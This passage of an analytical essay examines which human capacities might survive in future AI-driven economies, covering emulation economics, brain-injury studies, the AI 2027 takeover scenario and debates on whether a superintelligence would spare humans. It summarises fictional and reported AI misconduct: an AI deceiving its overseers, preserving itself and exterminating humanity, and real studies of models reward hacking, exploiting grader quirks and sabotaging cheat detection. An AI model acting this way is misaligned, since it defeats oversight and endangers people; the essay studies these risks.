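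His worst case is a worker who feels like a runner on a steep treadmill, with no break until death, more than 49 years away. In the best case, joyful eagerness is the most productive state, and the em era is close to paradise. Bostrom would like someone to be able to intervene if things went wrong, and ems to be able to end lives that had become worse than nothing.

Bostrom treats mood as something an owner could set separately from skill, whereas Hanson thinks the parts of a human mind are too entangled for owners to adjust it so freely. Antidepressants suggest that Bostrom is at least partly right, since they can change how people feel without making them lose their skills. But these changes are within the normal human range, and they don't show that a mind could work well for decades in whatever state suited its owner.

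Even if Hanson is right, the protection might be temporary. He expects the em era to last only a year or two of calendar time, although fast ems would live through thousands of subjective years. Bostrom expects machine minds to become less like brains over the long run, whether engineers build them from scratch or ems gradually modify themselves. Pleasure and pain might then disappear because some other system of motivation worked better.

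### Shulman's superorganisms

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) shows how much selection could do without any understanding of how minds work. Shulman uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. To exploit this willingness, the group would regularly save an emulation's state and find the moment when it worked best, perhaps just after a good rest. For each short task, it would start a copy from that moment and delete the copy when the task was done. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks of under an hour.

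Most people would object to being deleted, but some might not. Shulman cites a survey about a teletransporter that destroys a person's body and builds an identical copy elsewhere. More than a third of the philosophers asked accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept death. In a market where wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage would let emulations willing to be deleted outbid those who wanted to go on living.

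A superorganism could also improve its members by trial and error. It could teach a million copies of one emulation in different ways, or give them simulated drugs and surgery, then keep the best performers and delete the rest. Shulman expects most changes to the brain to leave emulations impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make them more productive. This method gets around Hanson's main assumption because it doesn't require understanding the brain, just as breeders can improve a cow without understanding its genes.

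Shulman fears that competition would force emulations to adopt profitable changes even if these risked insanity or altered their values. The eventual population might seem "utterly devoid of value" to earlier generations. But he also thinks that copies with stable, well-tested loyalties could inspect one another's territory and enforce treaties, which might lead to a singleton able to stop the competition. He therefore recommends choosing and training the earliest emulations with great care.

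In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson responds that values may not separate easily from the rest of a mind. Genetic and cultural evolution have long pushed humans toward loyalty to their teams, and pushing further would probably reduce something else, such as mental agility. Copies that have adapted to different jobs may also be impossible to merge again, so a group that kept returning to one saved state would innovate less. Ems could also get most of the benefits of cooperation from contracts and property rights, including an agreement, made before a copy exists, about when its life will end.

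These are serious objections to total loyalty, but they hardly apply to the saved states, which Hanson also expects ems to use. He estimates the saving from spurs at a factor of two or three. On either account, most emulations would be short-lived copies that have every human capacity but no time to use most of them.

### Three fictional cases

In Vernor Vinge's novel *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), the rulers of a society called the Emergents infect people with a brain virus. Technicians use equipment similar to a hospital scanner to make the virus release chemicals at chosen points in the brain. The victims become "Focused", or obsessed with a single speciality. A Focused linguist translates brilliantly but barely cares about friends, comfort or freedom.

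Here the human rulers decide whom to Focus and on what. They don't need the mind to have separate modules, because each victim keeps a whole brain in which some interests have grown and others have shrunk. Focus is therefore a more extreme version of Alexander's drugged workers. It also partly supports Hanson, because the Focused need people with ordinary judgement to look after them and to decide which problems are worth their attention.

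"Lena" (2021), a short story by the writer qntm, is written as an encyclopaedia article about the first brain scan that a computer could run, taken from a neurology graduate named Miguel Acevedo Álvarez. Mercator (2023), in *A Literary Analysis of "Lena" from an AI Perspective*, notes that users must convince the copy that the year is 2033 and that the original man is alive, or it may rebel. The copy's knowledge stops in 2031, so its performance drops in the early 2060s. By 2075 even its English and Spanish are out of date.

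Humans again do the selecting, in this case the researchers and customers who run the scan. They can leave Acevedo's mind intact because they control what he knows and when he stops. He can still fall in love, but nobody will ever run him for that purpose. In the story, a mind comes only as a whole, as Hanson argues, yet the outcome is close to Bostrom's world of endless work.

Peter Watts's novel *Blindsight* (2006) requires a much larger separation, between intelligence and consciousness. A human crew meets aliens that are far more intelligent than people but have no conscious experience. The aliens' vessel converses in fluent English learned from human transmissions, but the crew's linguist concludes that it doesn't understand the language. The aliens evolved this way and never had human capacities, so they are not an example of selective retention. But the novel suggests that humans could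 lose consciousness and remain intelligent. For that to happen, intelligence would have to work at least as well without consciousness as with it.

### Evidence from damaged brains

Brain injuries offer some evidence about which abilities a person can lose while keeping others. In *Severe Disturbance of Higher Cognition After Bilateral Frontal Lobe Ablation*, Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio (1985) described EVR, an accountant. An operation for a brain tumour had damaged his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. He still scored well above average on intelligence tests, but he lost jobs, went bankrupt in a venture that others had warned him about, and could spend hours choosing a restaurant.

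Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994), in *Insensitivity to Future Consequences Following Damage to Human Prefrontal Cortex*, reproduced this kind of failure with a card game. Players drew 100 cards from four decks for play money. Two decks paid $100 a card and two paid $50, but some cards also carried penalties. After penalties, players lost $250 for every ten cards they drew from a high-paying deck and gained $250 for every ten from a low-paying one. Healthy players gradually moved to the low-paying decks, but patients with ventromedial damage kept going back to the high-paying ones.

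In *Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy* (1997), the same group then measured how much players sweated. The ten healthy players began to sweat before choosing from a bad deck, even before they could say what was wrong with it, but the six patients did not. Three of the patients eventually worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing from them. Damasio's explanation is that emotional reactions in the body mark some options as dangerous, and that knowledge alone is a poor substitute for these reactions.

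If he is right, people can still solve test problems without these reactions but cannot run their own lives. That would be a problem for anyone who wanted an AI with executive ability but no such reactions. However, later experiments have weakened the explanation. Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004), in *A Reexamination of the Evidence for the Somatic Marker Hypothesis*, questioned healthy players more closely and found that they usually knew which decks were good earlier than Bechara's group had thought. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) rearranged the cards so that the heavy penalties came early, and patients with ventromedial damage then played about as well as healthy people. The patients' main difficulty may have been abandoning a first impression.

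The patients' bad decisions outside the laboratory still need explaining, and intelligence tests clearly miss something important. But an injury shows only what a brain loses along with a piece of tissue, not whether an engineer could replace that tissue with something that did the same job without emotion.

Pain seems easier to separate. James Cox and colleagues (2006), in *An SCN9A Channelopathy Causes Congenital Inability to Experience Pain*, traced a lifelong inability to feel pain to mutations in a single gene in three families from northern Pakistan. The people they examined seemed to have normal intelligence, but all had bitten and injured their lips or tongue. A boy from one family, who used to walk on burning coals for an audience, died after jumping off a roof. Biological humans clearly need pain, but software with no body to protect might lose it with little harm.

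Blindsight, the condition that gave Watts his title, bears more directly on consciousness. In the 1970s, Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues studied DB, a man who could not see in half of his visual field after surgery on his visual cortex. When they made him guess, he could point to lights he said he couldn't see and tell a horizontal line from a vertical one. *Intact Navigation Skills After Bilateral Loss of Striate Cortex* (Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues, 2008) describes a man who walked down a corridor full of obstacles without hitting any, although strokes had destroyed his primary visual cortex on both sides.

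People with blindsight can use visual information that they do not report experiencing, but their sight is much poorer than normal, and they often use it only when someone tells them to guess. In *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021), Ian Phillips argues that they may be faintly conscious of what they see and reluctant to call it seeing. The evidence makes it plausible that some simple visual tasks don't require awareness, but it gives little support to the idea that a person could lose all awareness and still work as a linguist.

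### AI ability without established consciousness

AI systems offer a different kind of evidence. They now do expert work in programming and mathematics, but researchers still disagree about whether any of them is conscious. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues (2023) derived 14 indicators of consciousness from scientific theories and checked AI systems against them. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among the systems of the time, which were much less capable than today's, but they also found no obvious technical barrier to building a system that had the indicators.

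One of the theories they used, global workspace theory, holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues (July 2026) studied signatures of such a workspace in AI systems. Such signatures are evidence about how information moves inside a system. To conclude that the system has experiences, one would also have to accept the theory, which is disputed. The Cogitate Consortium (2025) tested it against a rival, integrated information theory, in an experiment with 256 people, and the results went against important predictions of both.

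If today's AI systems are not conscious, then much skilled work doesn't require consciousness. If they are, Watts's aliens become slightly less plausible. Either way, AI doesn't show that anyone could extract the same skills from a human brain, because engineers train these systems from scratch. But language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so it is debatable whether their skill with language counts as a surviving human capacity.

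AI progress also casts doubt on Hanson's assumption that AI built without copying brains would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived. According to Scott Alexander of Slate Star Codex, Hanson based this partly on informal conversations with AI experts, who thought their fields had covered only 5–10% of the distance to human ability in 20 years. Alexander objected that surveys of researchers pointed to human-level AI in under 50 years. So far events have favoured Alexander, since AI systems already do skilled work and nobody has emulated a human brain. Hanson expected his analysis to be useful in at least 30% of future situations if his main assumptions held, but in only 10% without that condition.

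On his argument, human capacities are safe only while copying a whole person is the cheapest way to get something done. An employer that can train an AI to do the accounts has no reason to copy an accountant, so the accountant's sense of humour won't be preserved along with the skill. Human minds might therefore have no place in such an economy even if they can't be divided.

### Which abilities look separable

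There is much better evidence that a capacity can be turned down inside a whole brain than that one can be taken out and used elsewhere. Drugs can already reduce sexual desire and alter mood, and a mutation can remove pain without obvious harm to intelligence. No one has extracted a working skill from a human brain and connected it to another. Alexander's scenario of dulled workers therefore requires less new knowledge than Bostrom's market in modules, although both require emulations first.

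Practical judgement looks hard to separate from the rest of the mind. The patient EVR could pass the tests but could not manage his life, and Hanson is probably right that friendship and a wandering mind help with work that lasts for years. An employer may have to accept most of a human mind in an AI that runs a company, but not in one that does an hour of accounting.

Consciousness is the hardest case to judge. Blindsight suggests that a few visual abilities can work without it, and AI may show that many more can, but only if the AI systems are unconscious. There is no agreed test for consciousness, so it could disappear from an economy without anyone noticing, or persist in machines that everyone had assumed were unconscious.

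## The view that an AI would keep what satisfies its own drives, or nothing

Employers in Hanson's economy copy human minds because the copies earn money. An AI that already controlled the economy would not have that reason, so what it kept of humanity, if anything, would depend on what its training had made it want. The race ending of *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows such an AI from its training to 2035.

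### How the AI gets its drives

The story's fictional company, OpenBrain, first trains its models to predict internet text, which teaches them human concepts without giving them goals. It then trains a model called Agent-3 to behave as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and at first this works. The damage comes from the next stage, in which Agent-3 attempts long tasks and training reinforces whatever earned a high score. Its concept of honesty loosens until it no longer counts a convenient turn of phrase as a lie. Agent-3 also learns to gather resources and to impress and flatter people, at first in order to be a better assistant. Reasoning from that purpose every time uses computing power and sometimes gets in the way, so training gradually removes the reasoning and leaves the habits as ends in themselves.

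Agent-4 begins as a copy of Agent-3 and goes through much more training. Its graders can check whether code runs, but outside a narrow range of subjects they can't tell an honest claim from one that only looks honest. Agent-4 ends up with whatever mixture of drives scored well in training, such as writing code that works, budgeting computing power, and gaining knowledge and power. A single copy doesn't object to being shut down, which happens constantly in ordinary research, but the collective of copies tries to preserve itself and grow. It cares about what humans want roughly as much as most humans care about what insects want.

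OpenBrain's oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 despite signs that it is working against the company. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, and the two produce a joint successor, Consensus-1, which both governments believe will serve them. By early 2030, its robot factories fill the industrial zones that governments gave it and large parts of the ocean. It builds around people for about three months, then finds them too much of an obstacle. It spreads a dozen silent biological weapons through major cities and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours. Drones kill the survivors in bunkers and submarines, and robots scan the victims' brains.

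Five years later, datacentres, laboratories and particle colliders cover the Earth. The office creatures among them are "to humans what corgis are to wolves" and spend all day approving readouts of what is going on.

In a note to this scene, the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario, describes Agent-4's goals as a muddle that amounts roughly to doing impressive research, gaining knowledge and resources, and strengthening the collective. The Chinese system may have added somewhat different drives. The note doesn't specify which drive the creatures satisfy, but another note lists "impressing various automated evaluation systems" among the things Agent-4 did in training and wants to keep doing. The natural reading is that Agent-4 learned to want approval for its work, and that the creatures exist to provide it.

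### How the authors have revised their forecasts

Most of the revisions since 2025 concern timing. When the scenario came out, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for human-level AI, although their median estimates were somewhat later. In July 2025 they made their median for a superhuman programmer a year and a half later. By April 2026 they were moving their forecasts earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an automated coder, a system that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers. In August the AI Futures Project judged that actual progress was 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The group's forecasts now assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

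A later update shortened the timelines again. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that they should be shorter, but not by as much. He puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at a little under 50%, lower than the group's estimate.

None of this makes the office creatures more likely, because a forecast of when an AI will arrive is little evidence of what its goals will be. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an AI safety podcast episode, co-author Eli Lifland recalled the group's guess about the AI's goals, to which he thought they had given "maybe 10% or 20%". The guess was that the AI would come to value for their own sake things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as knowledge and power. The creatures add a further detail to that guess, so they must be less likely still. The AI Futures Project also considers it quite plausible that Agent-4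 would care about humans to some extent. According to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), an article on a Hungarian science site, the team puts the chance that misaligned AI literally drives humanity extinct at 10–30%.

### Why a drive for approval would keep so little

If an AI wants approval for its own sake, it needs something that approves. The approver must notice the AI's work and react with pleasure, or at least with the outward signs of pleasure. It doesn't need to fall in love, raise children or look forward to time off, and each of these would take up space, energy and time that the AI could use. The ability to disapprove would work against the AI's aim, since the approver might use it. An AI that designed its own audience would therefore leave out nearly everything else that people do.

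How much it left out would depend on exactly what it wanted.

| What the AI wants | What it would have to keep |
|---|---|
| A high score from a grader | Nothing human |
| Signs of enthusiasm from something human-like | Faces, voices and excitement |
| Approval from someone who understands the work | Judgement and knowledge, and probably much of a human mind |
| Approval that actual people freely give | Whole people, including their ability to disapprove |

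While humans do the grading, these four drives produce the same behaviour. A model that pleases a careful expert gets a high score, an enthusiastic response and informed approval, so training cannot favour one drive over another. The drives would lead to different behaviour only once the AI could choose its own graders.

For an AI to end up with something like the office creatures, its drive must refer to something human-like, there must be nothing non-human that would satisfy that drive with fewer resources, and the AI must not care about people as they are.

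The scenario gives reason to doubt that the drive would be about anything human-like. Agent-4 learned to impress automated evaluators, so if it wanted more of the same, it could build more of them. A drive to please human-like creatures more likely came from Agent-3's habit of flattering people, which Agent-4 could have inherited. Even then, a superintelligence would probably need far fewer resources to make a program that displayed a delighted face than to feed an animal in an office. The creatures survive only if the drive is specific enough to reject this substitute but not so specific that it requires real people.

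It is harder than it first appears for an AI to want human-like approval and be indifferent to people as they are. Training that produced this drive would have to give the AI a detailed idea of humans and make it care about that idea. The same training might well leave it with some concern for the humans themselves, which would give it a reason to keep whole people. If its idea of approval had nothing to do with humans, it would keep nobody. An AI would keep the office creatures only if its idea of approval involved humans but it had no concern for the humans themselves.

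It is also odd that an AI with this drive would kill eight billion potential approvers and then build new ones. The scenario partly explains this, because Agent-4 is still far from working out what it really wants when it hands the world to a successor whose task is to gather power and remove threats. The successor kills people because they are in the way, before anyone has established whether Agent-4 had a use for them. It keeps scans and genomes, so the mistake, if it is one, may be partly reversible from the AI's point of view. Whether it is reversible for the people killed depends on whether a stored scan preserves a person.

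### What fox breeding shows about the comparison

The comparison with corgis suggests breeding. In 1959, the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began the best-known experiment in breeding animals for friendliness, in Siberia, with silver foxes from fur farms. Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment with him and continued it after his death, described the method in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). From one month old, each cub met an experimenter who offered it food while trying to stroke it. Only the friendliest bred, about a fifth of the females and a twentieth of the males. In the tenth generation, 18% of the cubs belonged to an "elite" that whimpered for attention and licked people as dogs do. The figure was 35% by the twentieth generation and 70–80% by the late 1990s.

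Other traits seemed to come with friendliness. Some foxes had floppy ears, curly tails or patchy coats. Brian Hare and colleagues (2005) found that the tame cubs could follow a pointing finger about as well as puppies, although nobody had selected them for it. Many biologists took the foxes as evidence that selecting animals for tameness alone also changes a range of other traits.

Kathryn Lord, Greger Larson and colleagues (2020) challenged this in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*. They traced Belyaev's foxes to fur farms in eastern Canada, where breeders had been selecting for behaviour and coat colour since the late nineteenth century. Photographs from those farms show tame foxes and patchy-coated foxes decades before Belyaev began. Lord and colleagues concluded that his experiment can't show that selection for tameness produced the other traits.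 Trut and two co-authors disputed this, arguing that Belyaev's foxes were very different from the Canadian ones.

The critique does not change the main result, which is that selection made the foxes much friendlier. It does weaken the idea that anyone could predict what else would change. An AI that bred people for enthusiasm might also get childlike faces, better cooperation, or neither. The foxes also had a head start. People would have one too, because they already like to praise one another and some do so very readily.

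Breeding would be far too slow for the scenario, however. Foxes can breed every year, but twenty human generations would take about 500 years, and the creatures appear within five years of the killing. *AI 2027* calls them "bioengineered", so the corgi comparison describes the result, not the method. Taken literally, the comparison also implies a milder loss than the scene suggests. A corgi can still be afraid, feel pain and become attached to others. Breeders made some wolf behaviours more common and others less common, but removed very little. An approving creature made that way would probably still get bored and lonely in its office, unless an engineer found a way to prevent it.

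### Whether today's models want approval

A model can flatter people because training rewarded flattery, without wanting anything. The office creatures scenario requires an AI that seeks approval even in new situations where nobody is training it.

*What goals will AIs have?* distinguishes several possibilities, including an AI that wants reward itself and an AI that wants a proxy, a measurable stand-in that led to reward in training. AI Futures Project's *AI Goals Forecast* compares the first kind to a drug addict and points out that nobody knows what it would do if no reward could come. The world after a takeover is such a situation. An AI that wanted only a high number could set the number itself and would then mainly need to protect the computer that stored it. Office creatures make more sense as the product of a proxy. But as the forecast also notes, the goals a company intends would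 earn high rewards in training too, so anyone offering this explanation needs to say why a model would learn a proxy instead.

Training on human approval affects how models behave. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. Users rated the flattering answers as better, so a company that trains on ratings will tend to get more of them. These results don't show whether the models pursue approval as a goal.

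Cheating on tests comes closer to an AI acting on its own drives. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 tried to cheat in about 30% of runs on one set of research tasks, where it could see how the scoring worked. On another set, where it usually couldn't, the rate was under 1%. When METR asked o3 whether the user wanted such cheating, it answered no all ten times. The model apparently had the information that cheating went against the user's wishes, but tried to raise its score anyway.

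In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing 52 invented quirks of the systems that grade AI answers, such as rating recipes higher when they include chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit most of these quirks. The model also exploited quirks it had read about but had never been rewarded for exploiting, so it had learned something more general than a list of tricks. Of all these results, this looks most like a drive to please the grader, but the researchers trained the model to have it.

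Another Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), tested how far such habits spread. Models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated ways, and in 12% of trials they tried to sabotage code meant to detect cheating. Telling the models in their training instructions that cheating was acceptable removed most of the wider misbehaviour, even though they kept cheating. How a model generalises from a reward therefore seems to depend on what the surrounding text implies about the rewarded behaviour.

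The problem remained in 2026. In the AI Futures Project's August update that year, one forecaster thought it plausible that problems of "epistemics and alignment" would be the last obstacle to automating programming.

The experiments support part of the story in *AI 2027*. They show that training can produce a tendency to please graders, and that this tendency can carry over to new situations. They give much less support to the idea that the drive would be about humans, because most of the cheating targeted test programs. An AI that kept those habits in a world of its own would be more likely to fill it with easy tests than with the cheerful office workers in that scenario.

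### The case that nothing living would remain

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect a superintelligence to keep no living humans. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) includes a parable about a chatbot that learned in training to delight its users. In the simplest version, its superintelligent descendant keeps humans in whatever conditions produce the most expressions of delight for the fewest resources. In a version with one small complication in its learned preferences, it prefers synthetic conversation partners, and the humans disappear. The outcome depends on whether something non-human would provide approval using fewer resources, and Yudkowsky and Soares think it nearly always would.

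In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, part of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that happy, healthy, free people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. A human helping a chess program now makes it play worse, and doctors who use an AI to diagnose patients often do worse than the AI alone. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a superintelligence wouldn't need humans for a different perspective, as some people hope, because it could design a set of AI advisers that are far more varied than humans and take fewer resources to run.

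*But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?* applies this argument to horses, the usual hopeful example. The horse population fell by more than 80% from its peak around 1910. Some of the remaining horses still do useful work, and others survive because people love them. If someone had invented artificial horses that were cheaper, more affectionate and more fun to ride, even fewer real ones would be left. Humans would likewise need to be useful to a superintelligence or to have its affection. Yudkowsky and Soares think that humans won't remain useful to it, and that affection is unlikely if companies race to build it.

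*Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* argues that curiosity would not save people either. A chess program wins without feeling determined to win, and a superintelligence might investigate the world without anything like fascination. If it did value interesting minds, it could make more interesting ones than ours. The piece allows that the AI might keep records of people, or occasionally run emulations of them in a controlled setting. In the most plausible scenario it gives for humans to go on living, the AI meets aliens who buy a copy of the records and run it for their own purposes. The piece does not present this as a happy ending.

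Their argument about usefulness is very strong, because it is hard to name a job that only a human could do once machines can design other machines for any purpose. Their argument that far more possible outcomes lack humans than include them is weaker. The number of possible goals is little help in predicting which ones training will produce, just as the number of possible sentences is little help in predicting what a person will say next. AI systems learn from human writing, which is full of concern for humans, and the AI Futures Project observes that these systems seem to absorb some goals from their training data.

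### Whether slight care would be enough

Several researchers think an AI that cared about people only slightly would keep them alive as they are. Earth intercepts about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose almost no energy.

Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI before founding his own research centre, made this case in reply to Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). Humans have some concern for weaker creatures that already exist, and AI systems trained on human data might pick up a little of it. Christiano suggested that even a trillionth of an AI's concern might be enough. A trillionth of the Sun's output would be too little, because Earth receives about 450 times that much. But the Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, and Earth's sunlight is less than one part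 in 10²⁰ of their combined output. In *My views on "doom"* (2023), Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance that most humans would die because of one at 11%, so he thought there was about an even chance that most people would survive a takeover.

Soares answered in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023) that human kindness came from particular accidents of evolution, which AI training does not repeat. He also thought that an AI's slight care for people would have to be very specific to protect them, directed at the people who exist and at what they want. An AI that cared about something slightly different could find a better way to satisfy it than by leaving people alone. This objection matters for selective retention because a small, distorted concern for humans might produce something like the office creatures, or a zoo, rather than extinction or survival.

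In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky compared Earth's share of the Sun's light, about 4.5 ten-billionths, to the same share of Bernard Arnault's fortune. Arnault had about $170 billion at the time, so that share would be $77, and he will not send you $77 just because he would hardly notice the loss. Yudkowsky also rejected the argument that an AI would trade with humans because both sides gain when each does what it is relatively best at. The theory of trade shows that both sides can gain from an exchange, but it doesn't show that the stronger side couldn't gain more by taking everything.

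The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris objected that the essay dealt with trade and did not address AIs that cared a little about humans. The figures are also weaker evidence than they seem, because sending $77 to everyone on Earth would cost Arnault more than $600 billion, over three times his fortune. He has to refuse nearly everyone, whereas an AI would have only one humanity to provide for. People do pay for things they value only slightly, such as the survival of endangered species. In a discussion under the essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a reader noted that Jeff Bezos paid to raise Apollo 11's engines from the seabed and gave them to the Smithsonian. The public got something from a billionaire but didn't choose what it was, and the reader suggested that humanity might similarly get storage space for its brain scans.

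The essay draws a different conclusion from Yudkowsky and Soares's point about usefulness. Humans treat farm animals badly because farm animals are profitable, but a superintelligence would get nothing from people, so it would have no reason to make them suffer. The essay compares its likely attitude to how humans would treat a civilisation of intelligent octopuses if protecting it were completely safe and took almost no resources. People would then live well on a tiny share of the universe's resources but could never get more. One reader called this a very fragile equilibrium, because slightly less concern for people would mean extinction and slightly more would give them a share of power.

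The argument is weakest in the early years. An AI that has just taken over has only one planet, and people live on it. Earth makes up about 0.2 per cent of the mass of the solar system's planets, far more than its share of the sunlight. A patient AI would lose little by waiting, however. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that each year's delay in expanding into space loses about one part in five billion of the galaxies within reach. According to a note by the AI Futures Project, an AI that wanted to preserve Earth could take its material from Mercury and the asteroids. But an impatient AI would count a year's delay as a serious loss.

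*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* led to a discussion of an option that would take even fewer resources. The AI could let everyone die and bring humanity back later from genetic data and internet archives, with AIs playing the parts of humans until there were enough real ones. The new humans would have only what the archives and the AIs passed on to them, so even an AI that cared slightly about humans could lose many of the capacities that nobody had recorded.

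In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, distinguishes between an AI killing people to win power, killing them through the side effects of industrial growth, and actively wanting them dead. If the AI cares slightly about people, that is a good protection against deaths from industrial growth, because avoiding them would take so few resources. It is a much poorer protection during the takeover itself, when people could still fight back and the AI might lose everything by leaving them alone.

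The timing of a takeover could affect whether an AI spares people. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano now thinks that AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Consensus-1 waits until nobody can resist it before it acts against people. An AI that took over that early would have to deal with armies and with engineers who could still switch it off, so it might kill people it would have been willing to spare a few years later.

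## The view that humans would become parts of a larger system

Human capacities could also disappear without any takeover. People might hand AI one task after another until neither could easily manage without the other and the two worked like a single organism. Slonczewski's *Mitochondrial Singularity* compares this process to the evolution of mitochondria, which descend from free-living bacteria but kept only a few of their abilities.

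### How a bacterium became part of a cell

More than a billion years ago, a bacterium got inside a larger microbe and survived there. Either the host tried to eat it or the bacterium invaded as a parasite. Their descendants reached a balance in which each gave the other something useful.

A free-living bacterium has to find food, protect itself and cope with changes in its surroundings. Inside the host, a bacterium that lost some of the genes for these tasks survived just as well, so natural selection stopped removing the mutations that broke those genes.

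Copies of other bacterial genes sometimes ended up in the host's own chromosomes, in what is now the cell nucleus. Once the host could use such a copy to make the protein and deliver it to the bacterium, the bacterium's original gene was redundant. Slonczewski notes that mitochondrial DNA picks up errors much faster than nuclear DNA, so the original decayed rather than the host's copy. After enough of these losses and transfers, the bacterium could no longer live outside the host.

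By Slonczewski's count, the bacterium that became the mitochondrion had about 4,000 genes, and the human mitochondrion has 37. Thirteen of these code for proteins that help release energy from food, and the other 24 code for RNA molecules needed to make those proteins. She also says that about 1,500 of the missing genes now work in the nucleus. That figure is probably too high, because MitoCarta, a standard inventory, lists 1,136 human genes whose proteins work in mitochondria, and many of those did not come from the bacterium. Most of the bacterium's genes have left no working copy anywhere.

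A capacity can therefore stay in the part, move to the whole or vanish from both.

| Fate of the capacity | In the mitochondrion | Possible parallel in people |
|---|---|---|
| Kept in the part | Releasing energy from food | Having children |
| Transferred to the whole | Making most of the proteins that mitochondria use | Remembering phone numbers, which phones now store |
| Lost from both | Building a bacterial cell wall | Feeling sympathy for a patient, if a machine that feels nothing does the caring |

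The parallel is weakest for transfers. When a gene moves to the nucleus, the same instructions keep working in a new place. But a phone stores numbers by a method unrelated to human memory, so, like the pocket calculator, it does the job without preserving any human capacity. The same is true of much of what people hand to machines, though language models are the debatable case.

Capacities are also connected. Slonczewski points out that memory is closely tied to imagination, so people who stop remembering things may unintentionally lose some imagination too. Her example for feelings is a robot shaped like a baby seal that comforts people with dementia. The patients may be comforted as well as before, but if their carers gradually stop feeling empathy, none will be left, because the robot never had any. Bostrom fears that outsourced minds might not be conscious, which would be an extreme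 version of this loss.

### AI in the place of the nucleus

The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg develop the comparison in more detail in their PNAS essay *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, the opening of which Bownds (2025) reproduces under the same title. They imagine an AI embedded throughout society that advises people, mediates between them and learns from them. It doesn't reproduce and has no single location, but it works as a unit. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), humans in such a system could provide reproduction and energy while the AI served as its hub for information.

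Rainey and Hochberg use "evolutionary individual" to mean something that natural selection acts on as a whole, such as a human body. The ancestors of the body's cells once lived and reproduced separately, but the cells now nearly always succeed or fail together. Biologists call this kind of change a major evolutionary transition. Other examples include genes joining into chromosomes and insects forming colonies.

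Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes three ways in which AI might become involved in another such transition:

- AI systems that never reproduce could persist and improve through retraining while influencing which people do well. Today's language models broadly fit this description. Humans would still be the only part that reproduced, so there would be no new individual.
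- AI systems that copied themselves and evolved could form partnerships with people, as separate species do in symbiosis.
- Children could inherit AI systems from their parents. If society ensured that each child received an AI derived from those its parents had used, the human and the AI would pass down the generations together. Rainey considers this the clearest candidate for a new individual.

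He also suggests that businesses might become such systems. Businesses compete, but they don't normally reproduce. If a company stored its routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions in an AI, someone could copy the AI to a new site and recruit new staff around it. The companies that copied themselves best would spread, and they would probably hire and keep people who did what the AI told them. This could happen within years because it works through hiring rather than births. But it would change who had a job, not what people in general could do, because those who argued with the AI might be unemployed but would still be part of the population.

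Rainey expects the parts of any new individual to lose autonomy, as they have in every known transition, though not necessarily equally. When complex cells evolved, the host microbe gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, while the bacterium came to supply the cell's energy. Rainey sees no reason why humans should stay in charge just because they are the older partner and AI arises among them. Whichever part was best placed to coordinate the whole could end up controlling it, and humans could become essential but subordinate.

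Such a system might also have no mind of its own. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) asks what else a human–AI composite that already had some properties of an evolutionary individual would need to count as a cognitive individual. These ideas are hard to test. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the introduction to a collection of papers on the subject, raises the question of how anyone can assess guesses about a higher-level organism that doesn't exist or is only beginning to emerge.

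### The case for a partnership

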